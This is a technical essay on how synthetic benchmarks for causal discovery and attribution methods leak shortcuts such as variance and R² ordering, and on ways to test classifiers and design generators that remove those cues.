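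An algorithm can exploit this without an explicit rule about variances. Many algorithms choose the graph that predicts the variables with the smallest squared error. A variable without a cause in the graph adds its whole variance to the error, while a variable with a cause adds only the variance that the cause leaves unexplained. If w = 1.5 and both noise variances are 1, A has variance 1 and B has variance 3.25. The error is 1 + 1 = 2 for A → B and 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56 for B → A, so the algorithm picks the correct direction. If A is instead recorded in a unit ten times smaller, its values are multiplied by 10 and its variance by 100. The errors become 101 for A → B and 34 for B → A, so the algorithm picks the wrong direction, although the causal relationship is the same.

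Reisach and colleagues defined varsortability to measure how well the variables' variances indicate their causal order. It is the fraction of directed paths in the graph that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting half. In a chain A → B → C with variances 1, 3 and 2, the variance rises from A to B and from A to C but falls from B to C, so varsortability is 2/3. Sorting the variables by increasing variance puts every cause before its effects when varsortability is 1, but the variances don't help to find the order when it is 0.5.

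Typical benchmarks draw the weights uniformly between 0.5 and 2 or between −2 and −0.5. Two thirds of these weights are larger than 1 in absolute value, which is enough to make the effect's variance exceed the cause's in a simple pair. Variance also accumulates along longer paths, because each variable adds noise to the variance it receives from its causes. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in the settings that Reisach and colleagues simulated, and above 0.71 in common simulations with nonlinear relationships.

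A baseline called sortnregress orders the variables by variance alone. It regresses each variable on all those with lower variance, with a penalty that sets weak connections to zero. On graphs with up to 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two algorithms whose results had impressed researchers. In nonlinear simulations, an even simpler baseline, which draws an arrow from every variable to every variable with a higher variance, did far better than a random ordering. Its error in predicting the effects of interventions was 7.7 on one type of sparse graph, compared with 27.9 for the random ordering, and 7.6 on one type of dense graph, compared with 59.5.

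An algorithm and a baseline can perform equally well without using the same information, so Reisach and colleagues standardised each variable, which makes all the variances equal and reduces varsortability to 0.5. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances did far worse. The version of GOLEM that allows unequal variances improved somewhat, but it didn't recover the true graph either. sortnregress fell to the level of a random order because it had no differences in variance left to sort by.

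"Beware of the Simulated DAG!" argues that NOTEARS and the equal-variance version of GOLEM make larger adjustments early in training to arrows that point towards high-variance variables, and that the ban on loops then excludes the opposite arrows. It offers only as a conjecture that these first steps are decisive. Standardisation can also hurt an algorithm for a legitimate reason. If all the noise variances are equal and the data are on their true scale, theory guarantees that an algorithm can recover the graph, and rescaling the variables breaks this condition. The drop in performance shows that the algorithms depended on the scale of the data, and users seldom know whether that scale is the right one. On real measurements of signalling proteins, varsortability was 0.57, close to uninformative, and the algorithms didn't show the consistent advantage they had in simulations.

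### What standardising the variables left behind

After these results, many researchers began to standardise their simulated data, although the 2021 paper had already warned that this wouldn't be enough. In a chain where every weight and noise variance is 1, the variables have variances of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The correlation between neighbours rises from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87, because inherited variation makes up a growing share of each variable's variance. Standardising the variables doesn't change these correlations. Reisach and colleagues showed that a rule based on this increase can be used to infer the direction of a randomly weighted chain better than chance, even on standardised data.

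In *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) turned this into a general measure called R²-sortability. For each variable, they compute R², the fraction of its variance explained by a regression on all the other variables. R² doesn't depend on units and tends to increase from causes to effects. R²-sortability is defined like varsortability, with R² in place of the variance.

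R² does not always increase from cause to effect. In a chain of three variables with weights and noise variances of 1, the R² values are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.67, so the middle variable has a higher R² than its effect, and R²-sortability is 2/3. In larger random graphs, R²-sortability is often high under common settings. A baseline that sorts by R² instead of variance could match and sometimes outperform established algorithms, with the same results on raw and standardised data.

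A benchmark designer who standardised the data and then found that sortnregress performed at chance would have had good grounds to say that variances no longer revealed the answer. But it would have been wrong to conclude that the benchmark had no shortcuts, because a slightly different baseline could still do well on the same data.

Later studies found the R² pattern harder to remove. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) compared three ways of generating the data and found that R²-sortability varied considerably with both the generator and the type of graph. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) examined existing heuristics for repairing the simulations and found that none removed both the variance pattern and the R² pattern.

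It is also unclear how much of either pattern a realistic benchmark should contain. In 2023, Reisach and colleagues left open how common R²-sortability is in real data. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites measurements by Lohse and Wahl on two real time-series datasets with known causes, one of river flows and one from a physical apparatus whose causal connections the experimenter controls. The two datasets were at opposite extremes on both measures, whereas simulated data consistently show strong patterns.

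## Checking what the trained classifier uses

Baselines test the data, not the network. A baseline that succeeds proves that the data contains a shortcut, but the network may not use it. Even if every baseline stays at chance, the network may have found a shortcut that they missed.

Accuracy on a test set from the same generator can't show which rule a classifier learned, because a shortcut can score as well as the intended rule. *AttributionLab* relates this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many equally accurate models use different information. To find out which rule a network follows, the designer needs examples for which the rules predict different labels.

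### The conflict test

Suppose the planted feature is a pulse, square in class A and triangular in class B, and the generator accidentally makes the background of class B noisier. For a conflict test, the designer generates all four combinations of pulse and background, trains the network on the two original pairings (square with the quieter background, triangular with the noisier one), and tests it on all four. The table shows invented results for one network, with 500 test series per combination.

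| Pulse | Background | In the training data? | Classified as B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Quiet | Yes | 5 (1%) |
| Triangle | Noisy | Yes | 495 (99%) |
| Square | Noisy | No | 355 (71%) |
| Triangle | Quiet | No | 120 (24%) |

The network is 99% accurate on matching series. On the 1,000 conflicting series, its prediction follows the pulse in 145 + 120 = 265 cases (26.5%) and the noise in the other 735. The standard error of the 26.5% figure is √(0.265 × 0.735 / 1000) = 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 29%.

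The network also uses the pulse. Replacing a square with a triangle raises the share classified as B by 23 percentage points on a quiet background and by 28 on a noisy one. Adding noise raises it by 70 points for squares and 75 for triangles. A faithful attribution for this network would give the pulse some weight but place much of the weight outside the mask.

The standard error measures only the variation due to the choice of test series. A network with the same architecture but a different random start might learn a different rule, so the designer should train several networks and report how much their results vary.

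Reporting the two conflicting combinations separately is also useful. A network that outputs B whenever it detects either a triangle or noise would classify all 1,000 conflicting series as B. Its predictions would follow the pulse exactly half the time, the same rate as guessing, but the separate figures would reveal the rule because they would be 0% for one combination and 100% for the other.

A network whose predictions always follow the pulse may still give the noise some weight. For example, if the average score for class B is 6 for noisy triangles and 4 for quiet ones, the noise raises the score without changing any prediction. Attribution methods usually explain the score, so the designer should compare scores as well as predictions.

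Real networks can produce results as lopsided as the invented ones. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise four shapes, each with a texture that usually matched the shape. One convolutional network was 89.4% accurate on matching images. On conflicting images, it chose the right shape 5.6% of the time and the class indicated by the texture 87.9% of the time. A network of the same kind that first trained on random textures was 87.7% accurate on matching images and 81.2% accurate on conflicting ones. The two networks differed by less than two points on ordinary test data, although one mostly used texture and the other mostly used shape.

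Studies mix matching and conflicting examples in different proportions, so the same score can mean different things in different test sets. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses training sets in which the class and a confounder match in 95% of images. Its test sets keep, balance or invert this relationship. A network that used only the confounder would score 95% on the original set, 50% on the balanced set, and 5% on the inverted set if the inversion were equally strong. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) pastes pictures of clothing onto photographs as shortcuts and stores their masks. One of its test sets assigns the shortcut at random among ten classes, so about 10% of images still match by chance and a network that used only the shortcut would score about 10%.

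### Removing, moving and transplanting the feature

Unlike a conflict test, a test that removes the planted feature doesn't require the designer to name the artifact. The designer generates backgrounds alone, with whatever else the generator adds for each class, and runs the network on them. If the network can still tell the classes apart, it doesn't need the feature.

With existing images, an experimenter has to cover the object, and the cover may reveal the class. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), a study of radar images, sets a square around each vehicle to zero. In one control, a network receives only the map of visible pixels. If that network beats chance, the position or size of the square carries information about the class. A time-series benchmark whose classes differ in the length of the planted window would need the same control.

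Testing the original network on altered images and training a new network on them measure different things. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a large image dataset, does both with pictures of almonds. When the almonds were painted a uniform blue, networks trained on normal images, or on images with the background removed, were only about 14% accurate. A network trained on the painted images also did poorly. The first result shows that the existing networks couldn't classify from the background, and the second suggests that the background contained little information that any network could use.

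A classifier's accuracy can differ widely depending on whether the shortcut is removed or made to conflict with the planted feature. In another experiment, Park and colleagues laid a texture over photographs in ten classes and trained simple classifiers on features from fixed image networks. When the texture always matched the class in training, the classifiers recognised the object in 11.4% of images whose texture conflicted with it. With the texture removed, they recognised it in 35.6%, compared with 10% for guessing. They had learned something about the objects, but the texture usually overrode it.

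To test whether the network uses a rule that depends on position, as Geirhos and colleagues' network did for stars and moons, the designer moves the pulse and keeps the background the same. An unchanged prediction is not enough to show that the network recognises the pulse, because a rule based on the series mean would also give the same prediction.

Finally, the designer can place one class's feature on the other class's background. In the additive recipe, this means generating x = n_B + f_A, with the background from class B and the feature from class A. This swaps the whole background, so the designer doesn't need to know which of its properties, such as variance or frequencies, reveals the class. *Noise or Signal* (2020) similarly recombined objects and backgrounds from photographs. A standard model needed the background to classify 35% of images correctly. A model trained on randomly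 mixed backgrounds depended on it much less.

### Altered inputs and new draws from the generator

The usual objection to such tests is that altered inputs are unlike the training data, so a network's output may change because the gap is unfamiliar rather than because the network used the removed values.

A designer who has the generator can avoid much of this problem by generating new examples instead of masking old ones. For example, a newly generated quiet series with a triangular pulse has no gap or seam, and its noise level and pulse both occurred in training, though never together. This is a considerable advantage over real data, but it has limits.

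A network trained only on examples where the pulse and noise match has never seen them conflict, so its response to a conflicting example is an extrapolation. It might use both on ordinary examples but only the noise when they conflict. The designer could include some conflicting examples in training, but that would reward the network for using the pulse and produce a different network from the one under study.

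Some artifacts can't vary separately from the feature. The level shifts in the Length-Level data differ in length between classes, so if Baer and colleagues standardised each series, the background sits at −0.31 in one class and −0.57 in the other. To put the short shift on the lower background, the designer would have to subtract 0.26 from every unmasked step. The series would then no longer have mean 0 and variance 1, as every series in the training data does. Graph motifs have a similar problem. A five-node cycle has one edge fewer than a house, and adding an edge elsewhere to equalise the average degree changes the rest of the graph.

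The most dangerous artifact is one that always appears with the feature. Suppose the function that draws triangles also rounds all values to two decimals. Every new series with a triangle will be rounded, whatever its background, so if a network detects the rounding, the conflict test will wrongly indicate that the network uses the triangle.

Separating the two sources of information is even harder without a generator. The best-known set of conflict images has 1,280 pictures, made with a style-transfer program that combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples from this set in which the program separated shape and texture imperfectly. A model's apparent preference for texture may therefore partly reflect how well the program preserved the shape and the texture.

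### A network with weights set by hand

*AttributionLab* shows, with a training set of just two images, one per class, that a network can ignore part of what the designer planted. One image has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left. The other has a circle in the centre and another round object at the lower right. After training, the network classified both correctly. The experimenters then tested the objects separately, and the network was 100% accurate on images with only the outer object and 50% accurate on images with only the central one.

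The experiment cannot establish their conclusion that the network completely ignored the central object. Each percentage comes from two images, so 50% means one right and one wrong. A network that gave the central object a little weight, but not enough to overcome a default preference for one class, would have produced the same result. The demonstration does show that a network can be perfectly accurate without needing everything in the mask.

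Their remedy is to skip training and set the weights by hand. In the main example, each image contains patches of several colours, and the network has to identify the most common one. It detects each colour at each pixel and adds up the detections. Its building block is a function that is 1 when a whole number x exceeds i and 0 otherwise:

I_>i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

Subtracting I_>5 from I_>4 gives a detector that is 1 only when x = 5. A colour detector combines three of these, one each for red, green and blue:

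C = ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

It is 1 only if all three values are exactly right. The network just counts these detections, so every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally, and the mask follows from the weights with no assumptions about what training produced.

This makes it possible to trace a low score to the attribution method. Integrated gradients failed the test, which required an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of at least 0.5, when it used the usual black baseline. It passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey.

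The experimenters also used the hand-set network to test the objection to altered inputs directly. They added channels that respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. They then ranked attribution methods with insertion, which restores pixels in order of attribution and records the output. Adding the channels lowered the correlation between this ranking and the one based on the known mask from 0.42 to 0.02. For Sensitivity-N, another perturbation measure, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

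The hand-set network is about the size of a small trained network, with 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, but it doesn't behave like one. Changing a pixel's red value from 127 to 128 can remove the pixel from the count entirely, whereas trained networks usually respond more gradually. *AttributionLab* covers only convolutional and fully connected networks and presents its test as a way to reject methods. A method that fails on a hand-set network can't be reliable for every network, but one that passes may still fail on trained networks.

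### Varying how often the artifact appears

Another approach keeps trained networks fixed and varies how strongly the artifact predicts the class. Park and colleagues used handwritten digits drawn in ten textures, trained simple classifiers on the outputs of ten fixed image representations, and varied the probability p that the texture matched the digit.

| p in training | Accuracy, same p | Accuracy, conflict | Texture chosen, conflict |
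|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 56.8% | 9.0% |
| 0.50 | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 0.75 | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 1.00 | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

Classifiers that rely less on the digit have higher ordinary test accuracy, so a benchmark designer who kept only the most accurate ones would select those whose masks are most likely to be wrong.

The effect is far from proportional to p. The information that the texture gives about the class is

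log₂10 + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/9)

which is zero at p = 0.10, 0.74 bits at 0.50, 1.72 at 0.75 and 3.32 at 1.00. Between 0.75 and 1.00, the classifiers switch from mostly using the digit to almost never using it. A few mismatches in the training data may therefore make a large difference.

The timing of a conflict test also matters, because a result from an early version of a network is a poor guide to the final one. Park and colleagues trained networks from scratch on photographs with random textures, and these networks recognised the object in 30.5% of conflicting images. This fell to 4.7% after one further pass through data with a highly predictive texture, and to zero after 48 passes.

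Researchers can also test attribution methods on a series of networks that rely increasingly on an artifact. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) did this for methods that score named concepts, such as a smile, rather than individual pixels. Their method finds images that show a concept, hides the region that contains it, and measures how much the predicted probability changes. The ground truth in their main comparison also came from hiding regions. They recognised that this might favour their method and designed an experiment that didn't need such a ground truth.

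They put a coloured block, with one colour per class, at a fixed position in 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images, and trained a separate classifier for each rate. They measured reliance on the block by the gap

Δ(s) = accuracy on clean images − accuracy with blocks at rate s

which starts near zero and becomes more negative as s rises. A good method should give real concepts less weight as the classifier turns to the block, so its average attribution should fall along with Δ(s).

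The correlation for Hide and Seek was 0.85 on pictures of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. For TCAV, an older method that uses a network's internal activations, it was 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. For each of three versions of a third method, PCBM, the correlation either changed sign between the datasets or was negative on both.

The experiment requires only the direction in which attributions should change, not the pixels each classifier uses. But it still favors a method that works by hiding parts of the image. If a classifier depends only on the block, hiding a mouth will hardly affect its output, so Hide and Seek will produce a small number almost automatically. The experiment also averages over real concepts and doesn't check whether a method identifies the block. Each correlation uses only 11 classifiers.

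### Switching a background correlation on and off

Both experiments used a conspicuous, invented artifact. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, built a more natural one into synthetic images of German traffic signs. In the correlated datasets, each sign appears in its most likely surroundings, such as the countryside for a wildlife warning or a town for a warning about children. In the uncorrelated datasets, the surroundings are random. Both types come with three levels of camera variation, which makes six datasets. Each has 82 classes, 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images.

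They used the datasets to test the common belief that attributions on the background indicate a bad classifier. They conclude that the background's importance can reflect complex properties of the data and the task, and also how well the network has learned. One factor they examined is the sign's shape. A network has to compare the sign with its surroundings to find the outline, so attributions just outside the mask may come from legitimate use of the sign.

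Turning the correlation on also changes the lighting, not just the scenery. The designers chose 70 rural and 70 urban backgrounds and tried to match their times of day, but 13 of the urban ones are night scenes, compared with four of the rural ones. Artificial light appears in 13 urban backgrounds and one rural one. A network trained on the correlated data could therefore use lighting to tell urban from rural backgrounds, so a higher weight on the background wouldn't show that it recognises buildings or trees.

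### Retraining without the marked parts

If altered inputs confuse a network because they are unfamiliar, an experimenter can let it get used to them. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, do this for graphs. They remove the fraction t of edges that an attribution method ranks highest, continue training the network on the reduced graphs, and measure its accuracy on reduced test graphs. The score is

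GInX(t) = 1 − accuracy after removal and further training

so a high score means that the removed edges contained information the network couldn't replace.

They checked the procedure on graphs that contain either a house or a grid. Without further training, accuracy fell even when they removed uninformative edges first, which confirms the objection to altered inputs. With further training, removing those edges did not lower accuracy, while removing the motif's edges lowered it sharply.

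Amara and colleagues recommend the procedure for validating ground-truth masks. It can show that a mask contains class information that the rest of the graph lacks, but not that the original network used that information, because the retrained network may use something else. If a graph contained two motifs that each revealed the class and the network used only one, removing that motif and retraining would leave accuracy unchanged, so a faithful attribution would appear uninformative. Removing a motif's edges also changes the average degree, so a drop in accuracy doesn't distinguish a network that detects houses from one that in effect counts edges.

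Correlated edges also complicate the comparison between methods. On all but one of the datasets, removing random edges lowered accuracy about as much as removing the edges in the mask. Many popular methods, including gradient-based ones, did no better than random. Retraining at every level of removal takes a lot of computation, so Amara and colleagues don't propose it for routine use.

### Gradients that concentrate on one time step

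All of these tests need new examples or new training runs. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts using only a trained network and its training data. To create known shortcuts, they added a spike to the first time step of every training series in one class and left the test data unchanged. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%. The spike clearly affected at least 24 of the 40 datasets they tried.

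For each class c and time step t, they average the derivative of the training loss with respect to the input and take the absolute value, δ(t,c). Their score is the largest of these values as a share of the total:

SAG(c) = max_t δ(t,c) / Σ_t δ(t,c)

On GunPoint, the score for the class with the spike rose from 0.036 to 0.218. With a threshold of 0.15, the method detected the shortcut in 19 of the 24 affected datasets (79%) and raised no false alarms on the original versions, though one of them scored 0.146.

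The score is suited to a shortcut at one fixed time step. For a classifier that thresholds the mean of a series, the derivative is the same at every step, so the score is 1/T for a series of T steps, or 0.007 for 150 steps. This is the lowest possible value, so a network that uses the most common kind of class-wise statistic would look especially safe. The method also relies on gradients, so it can't independently verify a gradient-based attribution. The best evidence that the networks used the spike is the drop in accuracy when it was missing.

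### Holding out whole datasets

Many benchmarks have no generator, because their designers assembled them from existing collections. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, examined one such benchmark, which combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. It is for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules or obey instructions hidden in an email. The classifiers are linear models that take as input a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading the prompt.

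A linear classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy using raw activations and 96.6% using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a large set of mostly inactive features. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 17 remained, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. Based on the class shares Fomin lists, always guessing the more common class in a prompt's source dataset would be right for about 90% of the prompts.

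When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the main classifier had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then tested on each dataset in turn after training only on the others, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. With three other language models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920. The loss varied greatly between datasets. On one with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the classifier had not trained on prompts from the same source. On another, it fell from 97.9% to 96.7%.

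Holding out a dataset isolates shortcuts less precisely than changing one artifact, because a new source differs in topics and kinds of attack as well as formatting. A classifier that uses only legitimate evidence can still fail on an unfamiliar attack. To look for shortcuts more directly, Fomin left out each dataset in turn and divided each feature's resulting weight by its weight in the full classifier. The lowest of these ratios is the feature's retention. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin counts these as shortcuts. The count ranges from 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 to 28 with a cut-off of 0.7.

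Removing the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the source lowered average accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another, which suggests that information about the source overlaps with information about malice.

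Fomin also uses retention to adjust explanations. In a linear classifier, a feature's value times its weight is exactly its contribution to the score. Multiplying this contribution by the feature's retention changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The adjusted ranking may be a better guide to evidence that will carry over to other datasets, but it is less faithful to the classifier because it understates the contributions of features the classifier used.

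## Generating data in which simple statistics do not reveal the class

When a baseline or a conflict test exposes a shortcut, the designer can change the generator to remove it. Random placement removes a single cue, while building both classes from the same parts in a different order makes a whole family of statistics useless. None of the available methods forces a network to use every step in the mask.

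### Random positions and overlapping amplitudes

Placing the window at random prevents a network from learning one fixed weight per step but leaves the series mean unchanged. The designer can make the mean less informative by also drawing the feature's height at random from a range that both classes share.

Before standardisation, a threshold on the mean separates the 30-step and 60-step shifts of Length-Level with 99.3% accuracy. If the height varied evenly between 1 and 3 in both classes, instead of always being 2, the mean before noise would lie between 0.2 and 0.6 in one class and between 0.4 and 1.2 in the other. The best threshold would then be about 83% accurate.

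This is an improvement, but a network can combine the mean with the variance. In a series with a mean of 0.5, a short shift has a height of 2.5 and gives a variance of about 2.0, while a long shift has a height of 1.25 and gives a variance of about 1.4. The network can therefore infer more about the shift's length from both numbers than from the mean alone.

### One background for both classes

The designer can use the same background for one example of each class by giving the random number generator the same seed both times. Any peculiarity of the background, such as an unusually noisy stretch, then occurs equally often in both classes. This also rules out artifacts that arise when each class comes from a different source.

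Subtracting one series of a pair from the other also provides a simple check. The background cancels, so the difference should be exactly zero outside the two planted windows. If it isn't, some later step, such as standardising each series, has spread class information beyond the mask.

Sharing backgrounds removes nothing that the feature itself contributes. If the planted windows differ in mean or energy, so do the finished series.

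### Decoys in every class

A decoy is a pattern that appears in all classes and is unrelated to the label. It helps with attribution methods that mark whatever stands out, because they will mark the decoy along with the planted feature and lose points for it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a formula for such data:

x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η

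Here y is the class (−1 or 1), a is the pattern that carries it, d is the decoy pattern, ρ is the decoy's random strength, and η is noise. The three factors λ set the relative sizes of the terms. Since ρ doesn't depend on y, the decoy alone does not reveal the class.

Using the decoy may still help a network classify the images. In the version that *EXACT* (2024) describes, the class pattern consists of two blobs on the left side of an 8 × 8 image, and the decoy consists of two blobs along the top. The patterns overlap in the top left corner, where the decoy disturbs the class signal. A network can measure the decoy outside the overlap and subtract the disturbance.

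Two pixels are enough to show the effect. Let

x₁ = y + ρ + e₁ and x₂ = ρ + e₂

where ρ has variance 1 and the noise terms e₁ and e₂ have standard deviation 0.5. The second pixel alone predicts the class no better than chance, and the first alone is right 81% of the time. The combination x₁ − 0.8·x₂ is right 93% of the time. A good classifier therefore gives x₂ a large negative weight, and a faithful attribution will show it. This makes x₂ a suppressor variable, like the watermark that a network might subtract from the pixels beneath it.

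Researchers disagree about how to score attributions on x₂. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), an image benchmark, states that an ideal method should give importance only to pixels that depend on the class, so attributions on x₂ count as false positives. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) takes the same view, though it notes that a model can use features like x₂ to remove noise from the signal. This standard suits someone who wants to learn which measurements are related to a disease, but it marks a correct answer as wrong when the goal is to judge whether an attribution describes the model. Designers can avoid the dispute by keeping decoys from overlapping with the planted feature.

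### Matching the mean and the energy

A more direct fix is to choose features for the two classes that have the same mean and the same energy (sum of squared values). Standardising each series then shifts and scales both classes in the same way, so it no longer makes the background differ between them.

Some features can't be matched in this way. For a single level shift of height h over L steps, the sum is h·L and the energy is h²·L. A 60-step shift of height 1 and a 30-step shift of height 2 both have a sum of 60, but their energies are 60 and 120. Matching both quantities requires equal heights and equal lengths, which leaves no difference between the classes.

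Sine waves are easier because they average to zero over whole cycles. A wave of amplitude 2 over 30 steps has an energy of 60, as does a wave of amplitude √2 over 60 steps. The two classes then have the same mean and variance, but they still differ in strength at the wave's frequency. The Fourier coefficient at that frequency sums over the whole wave, so it grows with amplitude times length and is about 30 for the shorter wave and 42 for the longer one. Noise gives it a standard deviation of about 8.7, so a threshold on this coefficient alone is right about 76% of the time.

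### The same parts in a different order

Matching the classes on one statistic at a time leaves other statistics that may still differ between them. A stronger method is to find a transformation that turns one class into the other, because no statistic that the transformation leaves unchanged can then separate the classes.

For example, a 60-step feature can be +2 for 30 steps and then −2 for 30 steps in class 0, and take the same values in the opposite order in class 1. Each series has 150 steps with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the feature occupies a window whose start s is equally likely to be any step from 1 to 91.

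| | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the feature | 0 | 0 |
| Energy of the feature | 240 | 240 |
| Expected mean of the series | 0 | 0 |
| Expected variance of the series | about 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Steps near +2, near −2 and near 0 | 30, 30, 90 | 30, 30, 90 |

Reversing a series in time turns the feature of class 0 into the feature of class 1. A window that started at step s now starts at step 92 − s, which is still equally likely to be any step from 1 to 91. Reversal also leaves the distribution of the independent noise unchanged. So if x is a series from class 0 and R is the reversal, Rx has exactly the same distribution as a series from class 1.

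Let g be any statistic with g(Rx) = g(x). Then for every threshold c,

P(g(x) ≤ c in class 0) = P(g(Rx) ≤ c in class 0) = P(g(x) ≤ c in class 1)

so g has the same distribution in both classes, and a classifier that receives only g can't beat 50%. This covers the mean, the variance, every quantile, the largest value, the correlation between values any fixed number of steps apart, and the strength of every frequency. It also covers any combination of these, which a list of separately matched statistics wouldn't guarantee.

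The argument depends on the noise and the placement of the windows as much as on the feature. If the windows always fell in the first half of the series, reversal would move them to the second half, and the reversed series would no longer look like class 1. A random walk that starts at zero also breaks the symmetry, because it tends to move further from zero over time. Backgrounds in which each value is a nonlinear function of earlier ones also need checking.

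Statistics that do change under reversal can still give the class away, and one of them is very simple. To find the slope of the line that best fits a series, weight each step by its distance from the middle, t − 75.5, and add up the weighted values. In class 0, every step at +2 has a counterpart at −2 that comes 30 steps later, so the feature contributes 2 × 30 × (−30) = −1,800 to the sum. In class 1 it contributes +1,800. The noise has a standard deviation of about 530, so the sign of the slope is right

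Φ(1800 / 530) = Φ(3.39) = 99.97%

of the time, wherever the window lies. A designer could give one baseline the mean and standard deviation, another the quantiles and a third the frequency strengths, find all of them at chance, and still have a dataset that a single number solves. The slope was also the feature whose absence from Kats made SyntheticControl look hard.

A longer pattern removes this shortcut too. Divide a window of 64 steps into eight blocks of eight steps with the signs

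+ − − + − + + −

in class 0 and the reverse order in class 1. Time reversal still exchanges the classes. The signs are also arranged so that the pattern has no overall slope and no overall curvature, which means that fitting a straight line or a parabola reveals nothing. With heights of ±2 and the same noise, a cubic curve would still be right about 69% of the time. That is far too little to explain a network with 99% accuracy.

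### A few steps of the mask are enough

Even if the designer could remove every shortcut that ignores the feature's location, a network wouldn't need the whole feature to be accurate. In the 60-step pattern, the series drops by 4 at the centre of the window in class 0 and rises by 4 in class 1. Someone who knew where the centre was could identify the class correctly Φ(4/√2) = 99.8% of the time by comparing the step just before it with the step just after.

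A network needs more than two steps because it must first find the jump. If it compares the average of ten steps with the average of the next ten, the central jump appears as a difference of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The only planted jumps in the opposite direction are at the edges of the window and are half as large. The network can therefore identify the class reliably from about 20 of the 60 masked steps.

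A faithful attribution that marked only those 20 steps would get a lower AUROC for leaving out the other 40, as would one for a classifier that used a single step of a level shift. The pattern with eight blocks has the same limitation, since its first block is positive in one class and negative in the other. A designer could shrink the mask to the jump, but another network might compare the two plateaus instead.

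### Two shapes whose relation gives the class

*XAI-TRIS* includes a scenario in which the class depends on two objects. Every image contains a T-shaped and an L-shaped tetromino, a figure made of four squares. In one class the generator adds both to the background or subtracts both from it, and in the other it adds one and subtracts the other. Each tetromino is equally likely to be added (bright) or subtracted (dark) in either class, so neither reveals the class by itself.

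This is the logical function XOR, and it gives a firmer guarantee than the reversed level shifts do. An accurate classifier must use at least part of both tetrominoes, though not necessarily all four squares of each.

Total brightness can also reveal the class in this design. If both tetrominoes are equally strong, they raise or lower an image's total brightness by eight squares' worth in the first class and leave it unchanged in the second. The average total is zero in both classes, but the absolute total is larger on average in the first. On an 8 × 8 image with independent noise of standard deviation 1 and tetrominoes of strength 2, a threshold on the absolute total would be right about 78% of the time. Giving each tetromino two bright and two dark squares would remove this cue, because its brightness would add up to zero whichever sign it has.

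### What the SeqComb classes require

Among existing time-series benchmarks, the SeqComb datasets of Queen and colleagues come closest to an order-based design. Like LowVar, they have 200 steps per series and a NARMA background. The generator chooses two stretches of 10 to 20 steps that don't overlap and inserts an increasing (I) or decreasing (D) trend into each:

| Class | Inserted trends |
|---|---|
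| 0 | none |
| 1 | I, I |
| 2 | D, D |
| 3 | I, D |

SeqComb-UV has one channel, while SeqComb-MV has four and spreads the trends over randomly chosen channels. Researchers still use both, including in *TimeSAE* (2026), which describes class 3 as an increasing trend followed by a decreasing one.

A classifier can identify the class from whether the series contains an increasing trend and whether it contains a decreasing one. Class 0 contains neither, class 1 only increasing trends, class 2 only decreasing trends, and class 3 both. The classifier doesn't have to count the trends, or detect their order, because no class contains a decreasing trend followed by an increasing one. A network that follows this rule needs only one of the two trends in classes 1 and 2, although the mask covers both.

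The published scores fit this possibility. On SeqComb-UV, integrated gradients have a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.29, both averaged over thresholds, and TimeX has 0.94 and 0.34. Queen and colleagues treat recall as less important because the signals contain redundant information. But the same pattern would appear if the network used both trends in full and the attribution maps were too sparse, so we can't tell from the scores which rule the network learned.

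Simple statistics can still separate the empty class 0 from the others. Suppose, for example, that each trend is a straight ramp from −2 to 2 over 15 steps and that the background is independent noise of variance 1. Adding the two trends raises the average squared value of a series from 1 to about 1.23, and a threshold between these values is right about 85% of the time. The actual accuracy depends on the shapes of the trends and on the background.

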